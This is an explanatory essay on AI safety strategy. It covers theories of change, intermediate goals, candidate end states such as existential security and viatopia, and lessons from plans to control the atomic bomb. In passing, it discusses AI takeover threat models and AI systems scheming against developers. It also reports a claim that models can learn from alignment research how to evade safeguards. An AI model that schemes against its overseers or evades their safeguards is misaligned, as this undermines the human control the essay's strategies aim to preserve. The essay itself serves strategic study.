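# Choosing intermediate goals in AI safety strategy: waystations, end states and the paths between them

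## What a theory of change is and why AI safety plans need one

A theory of change is an explicit account of how present actions should lead to a desired outcome, including the assumptions behind each step. The term comes from the evaluation of social programmes in the United States, and foundations and aid agencies now use it widely. In AI safety, it applies to the harder problem of getting from today's systems to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) without losing control of it. Most planners aim first for an intermediate state, such as a pause in AI development or an AI system that can do safety research, and expect the rest to be easier from there. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls these intermediate states waystations.

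In one such plan, a funder pays for research on chip verification, which means methods for one country to check what another country's AI chips are doing. The funder hopes that the research will make an enforceable treaty on AI development possible, and that the treaty will give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. Each step of the plan depends on assumptions.

| Link | What has to be true |
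|---|---|
| From funding to a working method | Researchers can solve the problem, at a price governments will pay, while the method can still cover most of the chips that matter. |
| From the method to a treaty | Governments hold back from a treaty mainly because they cannot check on each other, and they would trust this way of checking. |
| From a treaty to compliance | Inspectors notice violations early, somebody is willing to act on them, and no major developer stays outside. |
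| From compliance to extra time | Developers do not find ways to build superintelligence with the chips the treaty leaves them. |
| From extra time to safe superintelligence | Researchers use the time to solve alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and above all not seek power against them), and whoever builds superintelligence applies the solution. |

The step from a method to a treaty looks weakest. Carlsmith questions how much AI labour alone could help bring about a pause if the main obstacle is political will rather than technology, though he allows that better tools for enforcing agreements could make some difference. The same doubt applies to verification research. *Foundational beliefs* (2026), an essay on AI safety strategy, similarly warns that too many planners have in mind "some idealized government they'd like to have" rather than the one in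 office.

Suppose the funder gives each of the five links an 80 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has about a 33 percent chance. The overall chance of a treaty could be higher, because governments might also agree on one with the inspection methods they already have. A funder who looked only at the individual links would probably have guessed a much higher number for the chain.

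### Where the idea comes from

Evaluators developed the method for neighbourhood programmes that tried to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs all at once. In *TOC Origins*, the Center for Theory of Change traces the method's roots to evaluation models of the late 1950s and to the logframe, a chart that links a programme's inputs and activities to its outputs and goals. Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar at Harvard, popularised the phrase. She argued in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) that every social programme rests on a theory of how it will work, even if nobody has stated it. She wanted evaluators to write out that theory in fine detail and then find where it breaks down.

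Weiss's example was a job-training course for disadvantaged young people, which she broke into fifteen small steps. Young people have to hear of the course, sign up and keep coming. The teaching has to be good, and they have to absorb it. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. Many of these steps fail in practice, which is how Weiss explains why such courses have small effects. In the best cases, employment is perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than non-participants. The plan also depends on correctly diagnosing why young people are out of work. If the local economy has too few entry-level jobs, even a perfect course will do little for them.

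Weiss's steps run forward from the activity. The Aspen Institute's Roundtable on Community Change, which had published her essay, reversed the procedure. *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning* (Anderson, 2004) describes its technique, called "backward mapping". Planners start from the long-term outcome and ask which preconditions are necessary and sufficient for it. They repeat the question for each precondition until they reach changes they can start to bring about now. They also have to justify the links between outcomes, the claim that no important precondition is missing, and the expectation that their activities will produce the early outcomes. Often they add the outside conditions that could help or hinder them.

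A list of activities doesn't explain how they would lead to the goal. An organisation that wants an AI treaty can publish its verification research, brief diplomats and complete everything else on its list without bringing a treaty any closer. Working backward from the treaty makes it more likely that somebody will ask what else a treaty needs and whether anyone is working on it.

Connell and Kubisch (1998), in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, say a good theory of change is plausible (evidence and common sense support the links between steps), doable (the money, people and political backing will be available) and testable (an evaluator could track its progress). In their experience, the intermediate steps are the hardest part to write. People readily name the final goal and the first activities, but when asked what they would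 be doing in year five, they often answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

Evidence that the method improves results is modest. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) reviewed six published evaluations of this kind. It found that the evaluations did not always connect their data to the programme's theory, though at least one identified unnecessary programme components.

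AI safety has its own example of a theory of change with the assumptions written down, if only in hindsight. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay in several parts on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the plan that its author took the AI safety community to be following in 2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary promises by AI companies to hold back if their models became dangerous.
2. Build AI systems strong enough to speed up research but weak enough to control.
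3. Turn the work of those systems into technical and policy solutions.

The community put the least effort into working out the last of these, and many hoped simply to "wing it", which is close to what Connell and Kubisch had seen in neighbourhood programmes. By April 2026 several assumptions looked wrong. According to the essay's second part, companies had adopted weaker promises than expected or loosened them, AI had advanced fast enough to shorten the time available, and the US administration openly opposed "AI safety". A reader objected that this had been one circle's plan, not the whole field's. That may well be right, but the assumptions are written down, so anyone can see which parts of the plan have to change.

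### Strategy, forecast and theory of victory

People often use "theory of change" interchangeably with several related terms, including "strategy". In the usual military formula, a strategy aligns ends, ways and means. A theory of change explains why the means are expected to produce the ends, which a strategy can leave unstated.

A forecast gives the probability of an event, while a theory of change describes what would make the event more likely. Someone can put the chance of an AI treaty by 2030 at 10 percent and have no idea how to raise it. A theory of change still relies on forecasts, because every link in its chain contains a small forecast of what will follow if the previous step succeeds. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that neither experts nor forecasters have predicted AI developments reliably, which makes these small forecasts a weak point in AI plans.

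"Theory of victory" comes from military thought. In *Theory of Victory*, Bartholomees complained that writers had spent centuries on how to win wars but had hardly any theory of what winning is. In *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, Brad Roberts (2020) defines the term as a set of propositions about how and why one side's behaviour would move the other side in the desired direction. He describes this as the causal logic that a strategy often leaves implicit, and insists that it "is not a strategy" itself.

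Writers on AI governance, the study and practice of the rules and institutions that shape AI, use the term "theory of victory" more broadly. Katzke and Bullock (2024), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, define it as an "endgame", in which existential risk from AI is negligible either permanently or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully, and a strategy for getting there. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily at once, and must prescribe action rather than rely on a lucky technical barrier. In AI writing, then, a theory of victory is roughly a theory of change that runs all the way to an end state, the condition at which a plan stops because its goal counts as reached. The funder of chip verification could have a sound theory of change for the treaty without having a theory of victory.

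### Why the final goal is hard to plan for

Backward mapping requires agreement on the end goal. Connell and Kubisch found such agreement easy to reach in neighbourhood work, because hardly anyone objects to higher graduation rates. In AI safety, people disagree about the goal. Some would count a world that never builds superintelligence as a success, and others would count it as a heavy loss. No one knows how difficult alignment will be either, so the last steps in any theory of change are guesses about technology that does not exist yet.

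AI companies and governments also react to one another, unlike the employers and trainees in Weiss's example, who could keep a course from succeeding but were not competing with it. A careful AI developer that slows down may just let a careless one take the lead. Katzke and Bullock conclude that an indefinite moratorium would take an unprecedented level of global coordination, with international institutions effectively controlling access to computing power.

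A plan with several slow steps in a row may also run out of time. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The company had said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a draft US law that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the law's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after OpenAI's target date.

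### Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith separates what planners cannot change, the *problem profile*, from what they can, the *competence profile*. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which kinds of training lead an AI system to scheme against its developers, or how much performance a developer gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to humans. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid failure, which means keeping control of AI, whether or not humanity also gets the main benefits of superintelligence.

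The overall chance of success combines the two. For each problem profile, multiply the chance that it is the real one by the chance of coping with it, and add up the results:

P(success) = Σ P(profile) × P(success | profile)

With three made-up profiles the sum looks like this:

| Problem profile | Chance that it is the real one | Chance of coping with it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
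| Middling | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

On these numbers, ten more percentage points of competence on the middling profile would add 0.04 to the total. Ten more on the hard profile would add 0.02, as would perfect performance on the easy one. This is why Carlsmith thinks planners should look for the most valuable marginal improvement rather than safety in every conceivable circumstance. A developer who insists on mathematical proof of safety may neglect more modest measures that would have worked. Still, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that amount to giving up in that case. The hard profile also has the most room for improvement in the table, so a project that greatly raised the odds there could add more to the total than a small gain elsewhere.

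What competence consists of is the other half of the model. Every AI developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that serve this aim:

- *Safety progress* extends the safety range, for example through better control over an AI's motives or tighter limits on what it can do.
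- *Risk evaluation* tracks where the frontier and the range lie, and forecasts where the next step in development would put them.
- *Capability restraint* holds development back or steers it elsewhere when the next step would leave the range.

To build superintelligence safely, a developer needs enough safety progress to bring it within the safe range, and enough restraint, guided by accurate risk evaluation, to wait until then. When there are many developers, each must meet this condition, because one developer's caution does not prevent another from building systems beyond its safe range. Shared research, common tests, norms and enforcement can help all of them at once. Carlsmith adds a background factor, the general health of a society's institutions, economy and public debate, which affects safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint.

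The model is deliberately crude. AI capability does not lie on a single scale, "safe" is a matter of degree, and a developer that could proceed safely may still choose not to. But the model is good enough to show what a plan leaves out. For example, chip verification mostly supports capability restraint and does not directly contribute to safety progress, so the funder's chain works only if somebody else is making that progress while the treaty holds.

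### The complaint about strategic clarity

In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led that work at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. For example, tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he called this a lack of "strategic clarity". After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, he reported very little consensus on which intermediate goals do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk. If anything, agreement had declined. The lack of clarity also slowed grantmaking, because with clearer goals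 Open Philanthropy could have funded anyone who pursued them well, whatever their wider views.

Muehlhauser thought the research that might fix this was very hard, and said that several people, including him, had tried it with little success. A commenter disagreed, saying that almost nobody had taken even basic steps such as listing the plausible intermediate goals. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* includes such a list. In late 2022 the research organisation asked 229 people for their theory of victory and their views on funding each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. By April 2026, *Foundational beliefs* counted among its premises that "many open questions have been resolved", but also that the future remains highly variable and that AI safety needs a portfolio of strategies.

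## End states: what would count as success

An intermediate goal is worth pursuing only if it leads to a good end state, and AI safety planners disagree about which end state to aim for. Some would stop once people can safely use superintelligence. Others would continue until the danger is permanently over, or until the world is about as good as it could be.

### Victory and costly non-failure

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers intended them to have, and end up dominating the planet with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means gaining access to the main things superintelligence could do for people, such as curing diseases. He calls an outcome with both "victory". Safety without some of the main benefits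 is "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

Victory in this sense is less than the word suggests. "Access" means only that some people could use superintelligence for good ends, whether or not they do. The safety doesn't have to last, even for the first few decades. One developer could achieve victory while another company's rogue AI is loose and about to take over. "Loss of control" also covers only power that AI systems take against human intentions. It excludes cases where people willingly hand their governments to AI systems, or where a doomsday cult orders an AI to destroy the world, though the results may be terrible.

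Carlsmith sets the bar this low partly to separate the technical problem from the question of what people do with the solution. He also expects safe superintelligent help to make it easier to solve later problems, such as designing the next generation of AI or dealing with careless developers. He sees trying to guarantee permanent safety now as an attempt to "solve the whole future." So in his later essay on paths, he says that his framing already aims at a type of waystation.

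Costly non-failure is harder to use as a stopping point. The world already has safety without the benefits, as Carlsmith points out, but nobody thinks the work is finished. A planner who would settle for this outcome also has to specify how long the safety must last.

### Existential security

Katzke and Bullock's "endgame" requires existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential) to stay negligible over time. They argue that society could not manage a moderate risk indefinitely, because even a small constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

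*What is existential security* quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1 percent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The risk has to keep falling or become extremely small, but it doesn't have to reach zero.

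Beyond survival, an endgame must also avoid locking in a bad or even a mediocre future, and it must leave humanity free to decide later what it wants, perhaps after a period of "long reflection".

Katzke and Bullock suggest an "expected time to failure" of several hundreds or thousands of years as a rough standard for security. This is weaker than it sounds. With a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the expected time to failure is 1,000 years (1 ÷ 0.001), but the chance of lasting that long is about 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

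| Annual risk | Expected time to failure | Chance of failure within 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 years | 18% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.1% | 99% |

An endgame with an expected 1,000 years to failure would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in its first century. Few people would call that negligible, and it is ten times the level that Ord considers only a good start. The average also does not show when failure is likely. A world that has an even chance of collapsing in its first year, but would otherwise last 4,000 years, has an expected time to failure of about 2,000 years. It would be better to state the chance of surviving a given period. If humanity needs a century to plan its future, a 99 percent chance of surviving it requires an annual risk of about 0.01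 percent.

### A near-best future

Existential security does not determine what people do with their safety, so some planners aim further, at a future close to the best one possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines the best feasible future as what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. A "near-best" future has at least 90 percent of the value of this best future, and a "mostly-great" one has at least half. Value here is measured by comparing gambles, so a future has half the value of the best one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and early extinction.

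By this measure, a rich, free and peaceful world could fall far short, for instance if it mistreated vast numbers of digital minds. In the essay's illustration, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the century, but surviving worlds achieve only a tenth of their potential on average. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while making every surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent.

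The numbers are only illustrative, and Forethought acknowledges that the view has an uncomfortable consequence. People who hold it should turn down many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful in favor of a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction.

| End state | When it is reached | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Costly non-failure | AI has not taken control, but people forgo some main benefits of superintelligence | How long the safety lasts |
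| Victory | AI has not taken control, and somebody can safely use the main benefits | Who uses them and for what, and whether AI takes control later |
| Existential security | The risk from AI is negligible and stays so, with humanity's options open | What kind of future to choose |
| Near-best future | The world achieves at least 90 percent of the best feasible value | Nothing, if the planner's view of value is right |

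Chris Leong, commenting on Carlsmith's essay on paths, observed that one strategy's endgame may be only a waypoint in another. Carlsmith's plan ends with safe superintelligence, but for Katzke and Bullock this is only a better position from which to seek lasting security. That security is in turn a waystation for anyone who wants a near-best future. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes the work of MacAskill, who would first aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can steer towards such a future.

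The stages do not always follow this order. A lasting moratorium could provide existential security without ever producing victory. Some questions about the good future may also need answers before the world is safe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century.

### Three candidate endgames

Katzke and Bullock discuss three ways to reach existential security, without choosing between them.

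An indefinite moratorium would stop AI development beyond some threshold everywhere. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power allowed for training and lower the cap as algorithms improve. He would make no exception for militaries, and would destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Anthony Aguirre, another advocate, argues that AI below the threshold could provide nearly all the benefits people want. A moratorium removes the danger for as long as it holds, but every country and company has strong reasons to defect.

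An "AI leviathan" would solve the enforcement problem by giving one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, the power to stop all others. The first developer to build such a system could impose it, or several could agree to create it. But the enforcer might be impossible to correct once in power. The economist Samuel Hammond proposes a "bounded" version that stays under human control, though malicious or foolish people could then misuse that control.

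Katzke and Bullock suggest that the enforcer is not worth having if the chance that the first such AI has harmful goals exceeds the chance that a moratorium would succeed without it. Planners should compare the chance of harmful goals with the chance that the moratorium would fail. Suppose that the AI has a 30 percent chance of harmful goals and the moratorium has a 20 percent chance of success. Under Katzke and Bullock's rule, planners would reject an enforcer that could have up to a 70 percent chance of working, even though the moratorium has an 80 percent chance of failure. Even comparing the 30 percent with the 80 percent treats the two failures as equally bad, when a collapsed moratorium, unlike a hostile enforcer, might leave time to try something else.

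Under "defensive acceleration", a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, governments would fund defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. They would also discourage or prohibit offensive technology until defences are ready. This plan keeps the most options open and doesn't require a permanent ban on advanced AI. However, it is often hard to predict whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. If restricting offensive technology requires an international agreement, the plan also has the same problem as a moratorium. Katzke and Bullock think it may work better alongside another plan than alone, which seems right, since one decisive offensive invention could undo it.

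### A permanent ban and a world ruled by a few

If governments banned superintelligence permanently and the ban held, Carlsmith would normally class the outcome as costly non-failure. It could count as victory if people got the benefits of superintelligence in other ways, such as through narrower AI or enhanced human minds. Katzke and Bullock say a moratorium keeps humanity's options open because people could lift it later, but they could also lift it too soon. A ban that nobody could lift would avoid this danger but would not keep options open. Either kind of ban might also deprive humanity of AI's help against nuclear, biological and climate risks, which an endgame defined only by AI risk leaves out.

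Suppose a small group rules the world with a superintelligence that reliably obeys it. Carlsmith counts this as victory, even if the group runs a totalitarian regime, because somebody has access to the benefits. He would not be pleased, since his ultimate goal is a good future for civilization. Katzke and Bullock's tests exclude such a world if nobody can remove the rulers. Ord's definition of existential risk goes further and treats an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe in itself. A benevolent oligarchy with contented subjects is harder to classify, because people will disagree about whether it is a mediocre future. This matters in practice because an AI leviathan could easily turn into such an oligarchy.

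### Plans to control the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons offer the closest precedent for choosing an end state for a dangerous new technology. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), this mainly led Roosevelt to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

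After Hiroshima, the idea became official policy. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, completed by a US government committee in March 1946, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and control all nuclear work with military uses. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that no state would be defenceless if the scheme collapsed.

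Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto punishment for violations, and the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first, requiring all atomic bombs to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. The United States refused to disarm until it could check for secret weapons programmes. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to a history by the US Department of Energy.

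The physicist Oppenheimer, main author of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, reports that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the earlier report, which suggests that a softer plan might have done better. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt it, because any staged process would have favoured one side at some stage, and Stalin would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat. Many American officials also expected their monopoly to last for years. The evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe's view, though historians know less about Soviet thinking than about American. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks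 closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

Even if the Acheson-Lilienthal plan had led to a signed agreement, it might not have produced a secure end state. The plan depended on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than assumed, as Summerscales explains. It also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make bombs from it, which Zaidi and Dafoe note is technically impossible. A treaty that depends on controlling AI chips would be vulnerable to the same kind of mistake.

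The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the same end state, an international authority with sole control of the bomb, but proposed a different path to it. In an essay written shortly after Hiroshima, which Katzke and Bullock quote, he argued that the United States could use its temporary superiority to make other countries disarm. He thought this might take "one or two wars", but that they would be brief. Einstein replied to such proposals that no military leader believed the Soviet Union would surrender without a ground invasion, which would leave Western Europe in ruins and the victors policing Russia for generations.

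The United States never tried it. The facts in Zaidi and Dafoe support Einstein's doubts. The country had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and Secretary of State Byrnes had already found that the monopoly gave him little leverage over the Soviets. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, surprising most American intelligence and military planners.

The world got nuclear deterrence instead, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. This has prevented nuclear war so far, but it depends on leaders behaving rationally, so Katzke and Bullock do not count it as existential security. Its record is weaker evidence of lasting safety than it seems, because even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1949, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear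 war for another thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A moratorium on AI would probably be harder to agree on than international control of nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development and expect large profits from it, while states controlled early nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe add that outsiders can detect nuclear tests more easily than AI projects, and that the danger of AI may never become as visible as the danger of nuclear weapons did at Hiroshima.

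AI offers more hope than the bomb in one respect. Superintelligence might escape its builders' control and destroy humanity, which the builders of the bomb did not have to fear. Katzke and Bullock point out that a country could therefore have selfish reasons not to build it. This helps only if governments believe in the danger.

A stable stand-off also looks less likely with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Rivals might therefore never reach a level at which both feel safe. Unlike bombs, AI could strengthen defences. Thieves can also copy a trained AI model, so a monopoly on AI might be even shorter than the American nuclear monopoly.

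Differences like these invite the objection that an AI "theory of victory" may be little more than a guess. Military theories of victory come from studying what failed in past wars, and nobody has yet fought for control of a superintelligence.

The best reply comes from Hatz (2025), whose review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that many uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike. For example, the comparison may show that a policy worked for nuclear weapons only because of something AI lacks, which is worth knowing before anyone copies it. The works she reviews also differ on what made agreement possible. One argues that the superpowers could agree on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. That would be a discouraging precedent for AI, because an agreement reached only after rivals both have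 superintelligence would come too late to stop them building it.

The reply works better for paths than for end states. Planners can learn from 1946 how a dispute over the order of steps blocks a treaty, or how a leading power overestimates its lead. But 1946 provides no evidence of how well any endgame would last, because the world has never reached existential security from nuclear weapons either.

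## Whether planners need to know the final destination

Planners who disagree about the end state still have to choose what to work on next. Political philosophers have long argued over whether people can choose well without first settling on a destination. They call the description of a perfectly just society "ideal theory" and advice for people who live in an unjust one "non-ideal theory".

*Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini, 2012) shows that several disputes go by that name. One is about what people owe when others do not do their part, and another is about how far feasibility should constrain principles of justice. For AI planners, the main dispute is whether a theory should describe an end state or only identify improvements.

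### Starting from the ideal

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls worked out the ideal first, assuming that everyone follows the rules and that society is developed enough to apply them. He argued, in a passage Valentini quotes, that ideal theory is "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of the more urgent problems of injustice.

*Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (Simmons, 2010) defends a version of this view. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens, 2017) explains the view by comparing reform to climbing, with height standing for justice. A climber who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak, where every way onward leads down. To avoid this, the climber has to know where the highest peak is and which routes to it are open. Similarly, a reform that makes society a little more just could still be a mistake if it closes the route to something much better.

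Suppose that voluntary safety promises by AI companies lower the risk a little, but also convince legislators that no law is necessary. A planner who thinks only a binding treaty can keep people safe would see the promises as a small gain that makes a treaty harder to reach. A planner whose end state does not require a treaty might be content with them. The two can't settle their disagreement about the promises without discussing which end state they want.

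People who think about the long run have also defended *A Theory of Justice*. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, considers a reform that sacrifices one generation so that later ones can live in a more just society. Nobody can judge such a trade without some account of what the later generations would gain. A long pause in AI development could be a similar trade if people alive today had to forgo cures to make the future safer.

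### Comparing the options at hand

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", which means fighting the worst existing evils one at a time through reforms small enough to check and reverse. He argued that people can agree that hunger or war is bad without agreeing on the perfect society. He also argued that a government that rebuilds everything according to a blueprint can't tell which of its many changes caused a failure, and has to silence those who object.

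The economist Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2008) that knowing Everest is the tallest mountain in the world does not help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. Similarly, he points out that opponents of slavery in the eighteenth century did not need a theory of the perfect society to know that abolition would make theirs more just.

Knowing the ideal would not be enough to rank the other options either. One society may restrict free speech while another distributes income unfairly. Both fall short of Rawls's ideal, but the ideal alone doesn't determine which is further from it, because that depends on how much weight each failing deserves. Sen also accepts that some comparisons will have no answer, but a partial ranking is enough for many decisions. For example, someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and someone who wants to build it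 safely can agree that thieves should not be able to copy the most dangerous AI models.

Sen is right about single comparisons, but Simmons is concerned with a series of them. If the landscape has only one peak, like Mount Fuji, a climber can reach the top by always going uphill, and Wiens agrees that Sen's comparisons are enough in that case. Simmons's argument is plausible if there are several peaks, because a climber who always goes uphill may end up on one of the lower ones.

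### A playbook and a sequence of small decisions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued for a "playbook" rather than a plan. A plan suits a venture that fails by default, such as starting a company, where several specific things have to go right. Karnofsky doesn't think AI is like this, because he sees a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety efforts barely grow. Each measure in his playbook helps a little if it partly succeeds and a lot if it fully succeeds, even when people neglect the others.

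Karnofsky's measures include alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and support for a careful AI company that stays competitive. A few good security specialists might delay the theft of a powerful AI system long enough to give its developer months more for safety work. Even voluntary standards that companies can partly evade would give them some reason to be careful. Karnofsky considers support for a careful company the riskiest of these measures, since outsiders cannot reliably tell whether its leaders will stay careful. He disclosed a conflict of interest: his wife is president of Anthropic, one such company, and owns shares in it.

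The five-step plan from chip verification to safe superintelligence had only a 33 percent chance of succeeding, although each step had an 80 percent chance. Five separate measures with the same odds, each useful alone, would deliver 80 percent of their combined benefit on average, and they don't require agreement on an end state.

This works only if the measures are separate. In Karnofsky's own picture of success, developers first build roughly human-level AI that is safe, and the world then prevents others from deploying dangerous systems. Alignment research contributes most to the first stage and standards to the second, so a failure in one could undo much of the benefit of success in the other.

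Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* makes a similar case for building better institutions. Watney, who became head of public policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in 2026, took the title from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1955 von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive its own technology. He rejected master plans such as banning dangerous inventions or abolishing war, and put his hope in day-to-day measures.

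Watney's main reason is that experts keep changing their minds about what is safe. Two or three years ago, he writes, the consensus was to include alignment research in the training data for AI models, so that the models would learn what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because models can also learn from it how to evade safeguards. A law based on the old consensus would have made the mistake harder to correct.

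He would therefore strengthen the bodies that can notice such changes and act on them. One is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he thinks would need only about $84 million a year to do its job well. He also wants experts to draft laws in advance, because major policy changes often come suddenly. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the United States created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a national education programme.

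The nuclear record offers this approach mixed support. In the decades after von Neumann's essay, governments agreed to inspections, test-ban treaties and a hotline between Moscow and Washington. But they took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests, and Watney notes that on at least two occasions the system depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. He expects AI to leave much less time. The word "correct" is also hard to apply, because better institutions can resolve disagreements about what AI will do, but some disagreements are about what people should want from it. Watney leaves those to democratic politics.

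### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks neither blueprints for utopia nor piecemeal reform will be enough. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he observes that past generations were confident in utopias that look dystopian today, and he expects ours would fare no better. Solving urgent problems one by one, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", gives planners no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. For example, society may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. A planner who looks only at urgent problems might choose faster cures at the expense of the long-term future.

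MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, a society that is "on track for a near-best future" without having reached it. On this view, planners can aim for viatopia without knowing the final destination, much as lost travellers can head for higher ground to get a better view, or a teenager with no career in mind can benefit from a good education.

MacAskill describes such a state by extending Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. *Societal* primary goods would benefit a society whatever future its members aim for. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and very low catastrophic risk.

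In MacAskill's provisional list, a society also needs ways to steer its future. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and help people achieve what they value. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

The "long reflection", which William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed earlier, is one version of viatopia. During this period, humanity would be safe from calamity and would debate what a flourishing society looks like before doing anything irreversible. Viatopia is broader, since a society might be able to steer towards a good future without setting aside a period for reflection.

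A piecemeal reformer would also seek many of these goods. The two approaches lead to different actions mainly when an immediate benefit would reduce society's ability to change course later, as with the faster cures.

### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that a step towards an ideal can leave people worse off. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse, and the best available arrangement will generally not meet the others either.

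A polluting monopoly is a standard example. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for the first unit of a product and 1 less for each further unit. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 30 worth of pollution damage. The monopolist sells 40 units, fewer than competing firms would, which incidentally limits the pollution.

| Policy | Units sold | Benefit to society after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the monopoly untaxed | 40 | 1,200 |
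| Break up the monopoly only | 80 | 800 |
| Tax the pollution only | 25 | 938 |
| Do both | 50 | 1,250 |

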